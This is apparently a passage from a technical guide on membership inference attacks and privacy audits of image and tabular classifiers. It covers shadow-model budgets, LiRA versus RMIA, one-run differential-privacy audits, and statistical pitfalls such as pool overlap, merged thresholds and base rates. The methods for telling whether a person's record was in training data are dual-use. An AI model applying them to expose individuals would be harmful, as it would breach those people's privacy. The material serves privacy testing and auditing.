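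Fitting a bell curve avoids having to observe rare events, but the curve's mean and standard deviation are only estimates. With 100 OUT scores, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.24 standard deviations. An error of that size would make the true false-positive rate 0.04% or 0.22%, depending on its direction.

The true-positive rate is even less certain. In the earlier example, with means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, it is 14% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A typical 95% interval around that figure runs from about 5% to 29% with 200 models, and from 9% to 20% with 1,000 models.

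Training more models does not correct a badly chosen curve. With the heavy-tailed t-distribution mentioned earlier, a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-positive rate still gives about 0.5%, however many models the tester trains. At a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate would be about 1.5%, a much smaller relative error. Reporting a single example's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore safer than at 0.1%, unless the tester has thousands of models. Flexible curves do not easily solve the problem, because they have no scores to fit beyond the highest one observed. Carlini and colleagues note that an earlier attack extended the tail with cubic splines, which easily overfit the observed scores and diverge beyond them.

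Aerni and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses canaries, which are examples chosen or altered to be especially easy to detect. Their canaries are 500 pictures with random wrong labels. The tester trains 64 models and includes each canary in half of them. This gives 64 × 500 × ½ = 16,000 non-member scores, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows 16 false positives, which is enough to count. The attack did nearly as well on the canaries as on the most exposed real picture. It did much worse on the 500 most exposed real pictures as a group, with a true-positive rate of 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

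Canaries show how badly a training procedure can expose an unusual example, but they do not identify which real examples are at risk. Jälkö and colleagues point out that real examples may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries. They consider it computationally infeasible to find the most exposed example in a whole dataset using the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and suggest using the AUC instead.

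### Returns to more models

Carlini and colleagues varied the number of shadow models in their attack on CIFAR-10, training half of them with the target example and half without it. The true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose quickly with the number of models up to 64, then the gains tapered off. It was 8.4% with 1,024 models, the same as with the 256 in their main experiment.

Standard deviations are hard to estimate from a few scores. An estimate from 128 scores is typically off by 6%, one from 32 scores by 13%, and one from eight scores by 27%. If the estimate is 27% too low, a score that is 2.26 standard deviations above the OUT mean appears to be 3.09 above it. The attacker would then conclude that only 0.1% of models trained without the example score higher, when 1.2% do.

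With few models, sharing variances across examples works better. The attacker still estimates separate IN and OUT means for each example, but calculates one variance from the IN scores of all examples and another from all the OUT scores. This ignores real differences in spread between examples, but the shared variances have very little random error. Carlini and colleagues found that sharing worked better below 64 models and worse above that. The difference was small even with 1,024 models, where separate variances achieved 8.4% and shared ones 7.9%. For language models, *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that attacks using one score per example performed best with 32 shadow models and that sharing was slightly better below 16.

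Whether to share the variance across examples depends on the number of IN or OUT models, whichever is smaller. When Carlini and colleagues attacked published CIFAR-10 models, they had 256 shadow models, but each picture had only 43 OUT models (those trained without it), and sharing the variance worked best.

The crossover at 64 also depends on how the models were trained. Jebreel and colleagues compared the two methods with 256 models. These are the CIFAR-10 true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

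| Training | Online, separate variances | Online, shared variance | Offline, separate variances | Offline, shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| The same, from a pretrained network | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A shared variance worked better than separate variances in every case except the online attack on the standard models. The researchers conclude that separate variances become unreliable when models generalise well. This is probably because the IN and OUT scores are then so close together that a small error in either variance can change the attacker's guess. On CIFAR-100, however, separate variances were better in the online attack under all three kinds of training, though only narrowly for the pretrained network (2.4% against 2.2%). Since both methods use the same trained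 models, the tester can run both and compare them.

These diminishing returns apply to an attack's success across a whole dataset. The standard error of a single example's AUC is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so going from 256 to 1,024 models still halves it. A tester who stops at 64 models because LiRA's success has levelled off will have a good estimate of the average but poor estimates for individual examples.

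### Working out a budget

Carlini and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 model takes six minutes to train. At that speed, one machine would train 256 models in about 26 hours. Four machines would finish in under seven hours, because the runs are independent. Faster code can save even more time. At the training speed Ilyas and colleagues reached, 256 small classifiers take about nine minutes.

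If the tester queries 18 altered copies of each of 50,000 pictures, scoring adds about 12% to the computation needed for training. Each model processes 900,000 pictures during scoring, compared with 2.5 million when training for 100 epochs on 25,000 pictures. Each picture takes roughly three times as much computation in training, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the network's internal numbers. The budget should also cover tuning, failed runs and a second batch of models to confirm the most exposed examples.

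For a large model, even 64 training runs may be out of reach, and the tester may have to use a method that needs few or no shadow models. Otherwise, the following numbers are reasonable starting points for models trained on random halves. The times assume six minutes per model on one machine:

| Purpose | Models | Time | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average leakage across the pool | 64 | 6 hours | The average true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, after putting all examples on one scale |
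| Ranking the pool | 256 | 26 hours | Which examples are probably among the most exposed, but not their exact order |
| AUC of one example chosen in advance | 200 | 20 hours | The AUC to within about 0.08 if it is near 0.5, or 0.03 if it is near 0.95 |
| AUC of the most exposed examples in a large pool | 200 to choose them and 200 new ones to measure them | 40 hours | The AUCs of the chosen examples, estimated from the new models only |
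| One example's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, from a bell curve | 1,000 | 4 days | A rough figure, such as 9% to 20%, if the bell curve fits the tail |
| The same rate, by counting | 20,000 | 83 days | The rate without assuming any curve, based on about ten false positives |

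## Cheaper designs and what they give up

A tester who can't do dozens of training runs can replace most or all of the shadow models with something else, such as the scores of other examples or a formula. The tester can still learn a lot about a model or a training procedure this way, but loses the estimate of one example's leakage, with a known error, that a full set of IN and OUT models provides.

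### RMIA: comparing an example with other examples

With two or four shadow models, LiRA cannot estimate how much an example's scores vary. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, make up for this by comparing the example with thousands of others. Their robust membership inference attack (RMIA) has four steps:

1. Divide the target model's confidence on the example x by the shadow models' average confidence on x.
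2. Do the same for another example z, drawn from the same population but not used to train the target.
3. Divide the first result by the second to get the ratio LR(x, z).
4. Repeat this for many different z. The score of x is the share of them for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a constant of 1 or slightly more. Guess "member" if the score is above a threshold.

As a formula, with p for the target's confidence and p̄ for the shadow models' average:

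LR(x, z) = [p(x) / p̄(x)] / [p(z) / p̄(z)]

By Bayes' rule, this ratio estimates how much more likely training was to produce the target model with x in the training set than with z in its place.

The two horse photographs from the first section show how RMIA works. The target model trained on the foggy one and not on the plain one, and its losses of 0.05 and 0.02 correspond to confidences of 0.95 and 0.98. If half of the shadow models trained on each photograph, their average confidences are 0.50 and 0.985. Dividing the target's confidence by the average gives 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for the foggy photograph and 0.98/0.985 = 0.995 for the plain one. LR is the ratio of these two results, about 1.9. RMIA therefore ranks the foggy photograph as the more likely member, while a loss threshold ranks the plain one higher.

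When γ is 1, a threshold of 0.99 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, because a non-member is a random example like the others and beats 99% of them about 1% of the time. That is a population average, and the rate for a particular example may be much higher or lower.

An attacker with only OUT models can use an offline version, which assumes that the average IN confidence is a × (average OUT confidence) + (1 − a), for some a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and the OUT average is 0.4, the assumed IN average is 0.7 and p̄, the mean of the two, is 0.55.

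Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared RMIA with LiRA on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten target models. RMIA is the offline version in every row except the last:

| Shadow models | AUC: offline LiRA | AUC: online LiRA | AUC: RMIA | TPR at 0.01% FPR: offline LiRA | TPR at 0.01% FPR: online LiRA | TPR at 0.01% FPR: RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | – | 0.686 | 0.5% | – | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
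| 4 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 127 | 0.552 | – | 0.717 | 1.4% | – | 4.2% |
| 254 | – | 0.720 | 0.723 | – | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The comparison with online LiRA is more reliable than the one with offline LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used the original code, but their offline LiRA results are much weaker than those Carlini and colleagues published. Even with 127 models, the AUC is below the 0.582 of a plain loss threshold. Zarifzadeh and colleagues point out the discrepancy and note that two earlier papers had also shown it.

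RMIA clearly outperforms online LiRA with two or four models, but most of that advantage disappears with 254. On CIFAR-100 with 254 models, online LiRA had a higher AUC than RMIA, 0.915 against 0.910. Zarifzadeh and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say in their conference slides that RMIA outperforms all earlier attacks in every configuration.

RMIA achieves most of its AUC with one shadow model, but its true-positive rate at low false-positive rates more than triples when the number of models increases from one to 127. The number of comparison examples matters less, and adding more requires only extra queries. In a test with 254 shadow models, the AUC was 0.683 with 2,500 comparison examples and 0.692 with 25,000.

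RMIA needs few models because it uses only the average of an example's shadow scores, which is easier to estimate than their spread. Comparing x with z also cancels any difference that affects all examples equally, such as the target being generally more confident than the shadow models. But without the IN and OUT spreads, a tester cannot calculate an example's own AUC or true-positive rate. Like LiRA's likelihood ratio, the RMIA score is only a guess about whether one target model was trained on x.

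### One-run audits: testing many examples at once

An auditor can check a differential privacy guarantee with a single training run. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, flip a separate fair coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, then train one model. They score every canary, guess "included" for those with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.

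The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. Differential privacy at level ε means that including a canary can make any resulting model at most e^ε times as likely, or as unlikely. Before seeing the model, the auditor considers inclusion and exclusion equally likely. After seeing it, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a guess is correct is at most:

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The value of ε limits an auditor's chance of correctly guessing whether a canary was included in training. The limit is 73% when ε is 1, and it applies even to an auditor who knows the coin flips of all the other canaries. Steinke and colleagues use this to prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads from an equal number of coins that each land heads with this limiting probability. The auditor can therefore rule out values of ε that would make the observed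 number of correct guesses too unlikely.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 75 are correct. If ε were below about 0.70, the auditor would get 75 or more right less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.70. With 750 correct out of 1,000, the bound rises to 0.98. As the number of guesses grows at the same accuracy, the bound approaches ln 3, or about 1.10. Practical guarantees also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails, which requires a small correction.

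Steinke and colleagues tested this with 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10 networks trained with DP-SGD, a training method that caps each example's contribution to every update and adds random noise. When the proven upper limits on ε were 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an ε of 8, the canaries reduced the network's accuracy only from 78% to 76%. However, the auditor saw the network after every update, which is unusually good access, and the canaries were artificial updates that each changed one of the network's parameters, rather than pictures. Steinke and colleagues also acknowledge that the 95% confidence is somewhat overstated, because they varied the number of guesses and reported the best result.

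A one-run audit cannot measure the leakage of any one canary, because each canary has a single score from a single model. Suppose that the auditor always guesses correctly on 50 of 100 canaries because they are so exposed, while the other 50 leak nothing and the auditor guesses correctly on half of them on average. That gives an average of 75 correct guesses. If all 100 canaries are moderately exposed and the auditor has a 75% chance of being right about each, the average is also 75. The bound on ε is the same in both cases. From it, the auditor can conclude that the training procedure can't guarantee an ε below 0.70, but can't tell which examples are at risk.

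### Why one-run audits can miss leaks

A low bound does not show that a procedure is private. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, demonstrate this with three simple procedures that have no privacy guarantee at all (ε is infinite), but on which even the best one-run auditor can do little better than chance:

- **Publishing one random record.** That record is completely exposed, but the auditor has to make many guesses and has no information about the other records.
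- **Publishing the whole dataset with a small probability, and otherwise nothing.** If the probability is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is only 50.5%, because a single run will probably publish nothing.
- **Publishing only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even.** Someone who knows every coin flip but one can work out the last with certainty. The auditor knows none of them in advance and can only guess.

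The third problem, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, is that the effects of different canaries on the model hide one another. They prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the number of canaries exposed at close to the worst-case level keeps growing as the auditor adds canaries. Auditors can then limit their guesses to those canaries. A procedure that badly exposes only a handful of people does not meet this condition.

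Interference also limits audits of DP-SGD. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD on 1,000 internal numbers with an ε of 2, and gave the auditor the same kind of access and artificial canaries as in the CIFAR-10 audits. With one canary per number and 100 guesses, the lower bound averaged 0.49. With eight canaries per number, it rose to 0.62, because the auditor could choose the 100 most confident guesses from a larger set. With many more canaries, interference lowered the bound again. Keinan and colleagues also proposed an adaptive audit, which reveals the true answer after each guess so that the auditor can subtract the effects of canaries already guessed. In a simpler, single-step simulation, the adaptive audit's bound kept rising as they added canaries, while the ordinary audit's bound fell once there were more than five per number.

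*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. It treats training as a noisy channel that transmits each coin flip as a bit, which the auditor tries to recover from the model. The analysis identifies when a one-run audit is feasible and when it is not. It also leads to an audit that gives tighter bounds from fewer observations.

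*UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run bounds are significantly looser, and may understate the risk, when the auditor can insert examples and query the finished model but can't watch the training. The score is part of the problem. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the plain loss, which has no baseline for each example's difficulty, because LiRA and RMIA both need shadow models. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) tries to provide that baseline by training a small additional model to predict what scores are normal for each example.

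### Estimating exposure from the last layer

A developer can also try to calculate what retraining would show. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start with linear regression, which has an exact answer. Each training example has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's own label. Leverage is high when an example's features are unusual. If the model's prediction error on a training example is e, its error without that example would have been e/(1 − h). With squared error as the loss:

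loss without the example − loss with it = e²/(1 − h)² − e²

Suppose two examples both have an error of 0.5, giving each a training loss of 0.25. If the first has a leverage of 0.5, leaving it out of training would raise its loss to 1, an increase of 0.75. If the second has a leverage of 0.01, leaving it out would raise its loss by only 0.005. Including the first example in training therefore lowers its loss about 150 times as much as including the second does, even though the trained model has the same loss on both.

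Deep networks have no exact formula, but their last layer is usually linear. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore treat the earlier layers as fixed and approximate the effect of removing an example from the last layer's training. For a classifier with two classes, one of their estimates is:

[(y − p)² / (p(1 − p))] × h / (1 − h)

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, p is the predicted probability of class 1, and h is a version of leverage adapted to classifiers. The estimate needs only the trained model and its training data. On CIFAR-10, computing it for a whole model took 30 seconds, compared with 13 hours to train 200 shadow models.

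To check the estimates, they trained those 200 shadow models anyway and ranked training examples by how often LiRA guessed their membership correctly. This table shows how many of the most exposed 1% in that ranking were in the estimate's top 5%, and how many were in the top 5% by training loss. A random list of the same size would contain 5% of them on average.

| Data and model | Last-layer estimate | Training loss |
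|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, new last layer on a pretrained network | 90% | 74% |
| California house prices, small network | 75% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 37% | 24% |
| Film-review sentences, small language model fully fine-tuned | 29% | 28% |
| Film-review sentences, new last layer on a larger language model | 8% | 11% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ImageNet), ResNet-50 | 18% | 22% |

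The estimate is a useful filter in the first few rows, but it still misses many of the most exposed examples. On CIFAR-10, using it to shortlist 1,250 of a model's 25,000 training pictures would find about 157 of the 250 most exposed. It outperforms the training loss only at the top of the ranking. Over all the CIFAR-10 pictures, ranking by the estimate and ranking by the loss each had a correlation of 0.81 with LiRA's ranking.

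In the last two rows, the estimate did worse than the loss. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the larger language model's new layer had barely learned anything. They suggest that the ImageNet-100 networks had instead learned their training data too closely, since some fitted up to 99% of their training pictures. Once a network fits nearly everything, a picture's remaining loss no longer reflects how hard it was to learn. The poor result on ImageNet-100 is worrying for a privacy test because LiRA succeeded most often on that dataset. A further approximation, which they needed because the last layer was so large, may also have contributed.

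On CIFAR-10, an estimate based on the whole network took more than two hours per model and found fewer of the most exposed pictures than the last-layer estimates did. The last-layer estimates agreed less with RMIA's ranking than with LiRA's, especially for models that predict numbers instead of classes. A developer can use these estimates to choose which examples to test, but they have no standard error, and in the results above their accuracy varied widely from one model to another.

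### Using similar examples as the baseline

Rita and colleagues estimate the missing baseline from the target model itself. They follow offline LiRA, but fit the bell curve to the target's scores for similar examples it never trained on, rather than to OUT models' scores for the example being tested. They call these similar examples neighbours.

They find neighbours either by searching the test set for the most similar pictures in the same class or by having an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produce altered versions of the picture. A neighbour must be similar enough to be about as difficult as the original, but not so similar that the model's memory of the original raises the neighbour's score too. An auditor inside the company can reduce this effect by scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, saved before the model had memorized much.

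Rita and colleagues tested their strongest version, which uses generated neighbours and an early checkpoint, on 500 canaries with wrong labels and 64 models per setting. RelaxLoss is a training method that reduces leakage without a formal guarantee. These are the true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

| Data and training | Loss-based score from Steinke and colleagues | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
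|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CINIC-10, no defence | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

Without a defence, neighbour-based scores perform nearly as well as LiRA. With DP-SGD, they miss most of the members LiRA finds on all three datasets. With RelaxLoss, they again miss most of them on CIFAR-10, but they detect 54% of members on CINIC-10, where LiRA detects 78%, and 85% on CIFAR-100, where LiRA detects 98%. A low detection rate from these scores is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. The scores also improve one-run audits. For the CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, the average lower bound on ε was 1.29 with the loss-based score, 1.78 with neighbour-based scores and 2.99 with LiRA.

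These results probably overstate how well the method works. Rita and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for the image generator, reported the best one, and chose the checkpoint that showed the most leakage. Canaries with wrong labels are also much easier to detect than ordinary pictures. The rates pool all the canaries, so they do not show whether neighbours and LiRA identify the same ones.

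This bell curve also describes how scores vary between pictures in a single training run, whereas LiRA's describes how one picture's score varies between runs. The two kinds of variation may be similar, but a tester cannot check this for a given picture without training shadow models. Rita and colleagues say they have no reliable way to judge in advance whether a neighbour is a good one.

### Choosing between the designs

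A one-run audit suits a developer who needs to check a claimed ε, and RMIA suits an attacker or auditor who can train a few shadow models and wants to identify which examples were in one target model's training set. To find exposed examples, a tester can start by shortlisting candidates with the last-layer estimate, which takes the least compute. The tester can then randomly include or exclude only the shortlisted examples and keep the rest of the data in every training set, which makes the models more like the deployed one. Measuring each shortlisted example's AUC precisely still takes about 200 models.

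| Design | Training runs | Access needed | Estimate for each example? | Can the tester quantify the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 200 or more | Training data, training configuration and model outputs | Yes, the effect of training on it | Yes, with a standard error for each example |
| RMIA | 1 to 4, plus the target | Target's confidences and data from the same population | Only a guess about one target model | Only as average error rates over examples whose membership is known |
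| One-run audit | 1 | Control over which canaries enter training, and ideally every update | No | Yes, as a confidence bound on ε for the procedure |
| Last-layer estimate | None beyond the target | Target's last layer and its training data | A ranking score | Only by training shadow models |
| Neighbours | None beyond the target | Target's confidences and similar examples, and ideally early checkpoints | Only a guess about one target model | Average error rates from known members and non-members, but not the error in an example's baseline |

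## Errors that make leakage look larger or smaller than it is

Training more models reduces the random error in a leakage estimate, but not errors from how the tester draws the data, merges the scores or chooses the target. Most of these errors make leakage look larger than it is. A tester can even find leakage where there is none, for instance if the members and non-members come from different periods. Weak attacks make leakage look smaller, as do averages that hide a few badly exposed people.

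### Overlapping subsets of one pool

Two random halves of a pool share half their examples on average, while two datasets drawn separately from a large population share almost none. Models trained on overlapping data are more alike, so an example's scores vary too little from model to model. The gap between its average IN and OUT scores stays about the same, so the two sets of scores look easier to tell apart than they would with separately drawn data.

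Jälkö and colleagues take the size of this effect from the statistics of surveys. If N is the number of training examples and N₊ is the number in the pool:

f = 1 − N/N₊

variance across subsets of one pool ≈ f × variance across fresh datasets

The factor is easiest to derive for a simple average. Suppose a score depends on the average of some quantity over 500 training examples, and that quantity has a variance of 1 in the population. With fresh data, the average has a variance of 1/500, or 0.002. If the 500 examples come from a pool of 1,000, part of that variance comes from differences between pools, whose averages have a variance of 1/1,000, or 0.001. A tester with only one pool sees only the remaining 0.001, which is half of the total and matches f = 1 − 500/1,000.

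For scores that follow bell curves, the effect on the AUC is:

observed AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(population AUC) / √f)

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, and the population AUC is the one that fresh datasets would give. If it is 0.70, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.524. Random halves have an f of 0.5, and 0.524/√0.5 is 0.742, so the observed AUC is Φ(0.742), or about 0.77. If the IN and OUT scores have equal spreads, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from about 6% to 10%. An example that leaks nothing still has an AUC of 0.5. Larger sampling fractions inflate the result much more:

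| Sampling fraction | f | Observed AUC when the population AUC is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.95 |

If the AUC falls when a tester enlarges the pool but keeps the number of training examples fixed, overlap was inflating it.

Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction divides the observed IN and OUT variances by f before calculating the AUC. If the tester instead counts true and false positives among real target models, the targets' scores also need correcting, because those models came from the pool too. The correction multiplies each score's distance from the average of its own group, IN or OUT, by 1/√f. This step uses the true membership of every example, so it can be used in an evaluation but not in an attack.

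The simple correction goes too far when much of the variation comes from random starting values and data order, which overlap does not reduce. The decomposed correction separates the two sources:

observed variance = f × (variance from the choice of data) + (variance from everything else)

The tester measures the variance at two sampling fractions, keeping the number of training examples the same and changing the pool size, then solves for the contributions from the choice of data and from everything else. Suppose an example's scores have a variance of 1.0 when f is 0.8 and 0.8 when f is 0.4. The choice of data then contributes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and everything else contributes 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so fresh datasets would give a variance of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Random halves would give 0.85, which the simple correction doubles to 1.7. If the IN and OUT averages differ by 1 and both groups have these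 variances, the population AUC is 0.75. The uncorrected estimate is 0.78 and the simple correction gives 0.71, so the simple correction has the larger error.

Jälkö and colleagues tested both corrections on 100 examples from each of two datasets. For Adult, a set of census records, they used TabPFN to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. TabPFN is a pretrained network that reads the training records as input instead of adjusting its weights. For Patch Camelyon, the tissue images, they trained a new last layer on a pretrained image network. They kept the training sets at 1,000 examples and varied the pool size so that the sampling fraction ran from 10% to 90%. For the population reference, they drew training sets from all the available data, with and without each example.

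On both datasets, the uncorrected average AUC was too high, and the error grew with the sampling fraction. Both corrections brought the Patch Camelyon results close to the reference. On Adult, the simple correction made the AUC too low at large fractions, while the decomposed correction generally stayed closer to the reference.

They recommend applying at least the simple correction to every test that uses shadow models. That advice is less safe for networks trained from scratch, because neither experiment included them and their scores may depend heavily on the random seed. A tester can check for this dependence by training several models on one fixed subset with different seeds. The variance among these models' scores is the part of the total variance that needs no correction, and measuring it this way doesn't require a second pool.

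### Whether a fixed pool needs the correction

The correction is right for measuring how much a training procedure leaks about an example when the rest of the data could be any sample from the population. Other questions need a different amount of variation. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi et al., 2021) defines several versions of the membership game, which differ in whether the challenger redraws the record, the dataset or the model in each round. All of them measure some kind of leakage, but success means something different in each.

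The variances in the example above give three different answers for the same record:

| What varies from model to model | f | Variance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the population, and the random seed | 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| The choice of half from a known pool, and the random seed | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Only the random seed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The first row suits a developer comparing training methods for future datasets. The second suits a hospital that trains on half of its patient register, if an attacker might have the whole register. The uncorrected figure is right for that hospital, and the correction would make leakage look too small. The third row describes an attacker who knows all the other training examples. It is also closest to differential privacy because, as Aerni and colleagues point out, the false-positive and true-positive rates that differential privacy limits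 depend on the randomness of training, not on a random choice of dataset.

The third row is only a rough guide to any particular dataset, because it keeps the average gap between IN and OUT scores, and the actual gap depends on the other examples in the dataset. Adjusting the variance cannot correct for this. Guépin and colleagues compared each record's AUC in one fixed dataset with its AUC over random datasets, using the Synthpop generator on census records. The two differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of records and by up to 0.26.

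### One threshold for every example

Merging all examples' scores under one threshold sets only their average false-positive rate. Jälkö and colleagues prove this by noting that picking a random non-member score from the merged list is the same as picking a random example and then one of its OUT scores. The chance that the score is above the threshold is therefore the average of the examples' separate false-positive rates, which can be very unequal.

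Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples leak, with IN and OUT averages 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the other 900 leak nothing. The likelihood ratio of an example that leaks nothing is always 1, so a threshold above 1 never flags it. A merged false-positive rate of 1% therefore means a rate of 10% for the 100 leaking examples. At that rate, the attack detects 59% of their IN models, so the merged true-positive rate is 5.9%. If each example instead had its own threshold, set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would detect 20% of the IN models for the 100 leaking examples and 1% for the other 900, an average of 2.9%.

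Merging correct likelihood ratios can never make the average true-positive rate too low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a single threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the most true positives for a given number of false positives, because it allows more false positives on the examples where they yield the most true positives. The merged figure therefore suits an attacker who wants to find as many members as possible and does not care who is wrongly accused, but it does not describe how well the attack works on a typical person at a stated false-positive rate.

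This error produces a wide spread in false-positive rates across examples. The tester can check for it by calculating the fraction of each example's OUT scores that are above the common threshold. Standardising each example's scores by its OUT mean and standard deviation before merging removes most of the spread. Offline LiRA already puts the scores on this scale, so it avoids the problem. However, a threshold on rescaled scores is not the best test when the IN and OUT spreads differ, and it can miss members whose IN scores are much less spread out than their OUT scores.

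Jälkö and colleagues ran their comparison with 4,096 models, on Adult and fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers. Merging the plain likelihood ratios gave too high an average in every setting, and training more models did not help. Correcting for the shared pool as well lowered the estimates but did not change this pattern. The error also affects comparisons between defences. It depends on how unevenly the examples leak, so a defence could look better only because it makes leakage more even.

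### Overconfident targets

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier tests of LiRA exaggerated the threat by attacking models that were far too confident on their training data. Accuracy does not always reveal this overconfidence. Their standard CIFAR-10 models correctly classified 99.9% of training pictures and 93.6% of new ones, a fairly small gap, but the average loss was 71 times as high on new pictures as on training pictures.

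They repeated the attack after adding stronger measures against overfitting and, for the image datasets, starting from a pretrained network. These are the results for online LiRA:

| Data and training | Accuracy on new data | Test loss divided by training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger measures | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger measures and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
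| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger measures | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger measures and pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| German traffic signs, standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| German traffic signs, stronger measures and pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shoppers' purchases, standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shoppers' purchases, stronger measures | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

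Leakage fell in every case, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Across 41 configurations, a higher loss ratio went with a higher true-positive rate, so a developer can use the ratio as a quick warning sign. However, it cannot replace the test, because the standard purchase models have a ratio of only 1.7 but a true-positive rate 16 times that of the standard traffic-sign models.

High leakage measured on an overconfident model is real, but applying the figure to a better-regularised model is an error. Testing the configuration that the developer will release avoids this. These true-positive rates are also averages over each dataset, so they do not show how much the stronger measures protect the most exposed examples.

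### The share of candidates who are members

Most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. This does not distort the true-positive or false-positive rate, but it gives a misleading idea of how often a flag is right. That share is called precision, and it depends on π, the share of candidates who are members:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

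| Share of candidates who are members | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A report that quotes precision without the share of members is therefore uninformative, and a tester should give the figure for several shares.

Jebreel and Sánchez consider shares of 10% or less realistic because training sets usually contain a small part of the population. That is reasonable for an attacker who screens a whole city. But an employer who already knows that an employee attended a certain clinic during a certain study might start from a 50% chance of membership, and the same flag would then be strong evidence.

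### Thresholds set with the target's own data

A tester who reports a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate usually sets the threshold from the target model's scores for known non-members. An outside attacker doesn't know which examples are non-members, so Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from shadow models. For each of their 256 target models, they used the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255.

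The sign of this error is an attack that appears to make no mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the threshold has to be above every non-member's score, so precision is 100% by construction, whatever the share of members. Thresholds from shadow models gave these results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10, when the intended false-positive rate was 0.001%:

| Training | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
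|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Stronger measures and pretrained | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The average false-positive rate of 0.033% was 33 times too high, but the errors may have been concentrated in very few targets. The standard deviation between targets was 0.466 percentage points, and a single target among the 256 with a rate of about 7.5% would produce almost all of that average and spread. When the attack shared one variance across examples, the average false-positive rate was 0.002%, and precision with members making up 1% of examples was 80% instead of 66.5%.

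A single false positive can also change precision sharply at this extreme. With stronger measures against overfitting, the true-positive rate was 0.22%. At that rate, if 1% of candidates are members, precision is 100% for a target with no false positives and about 36% for a target with one.

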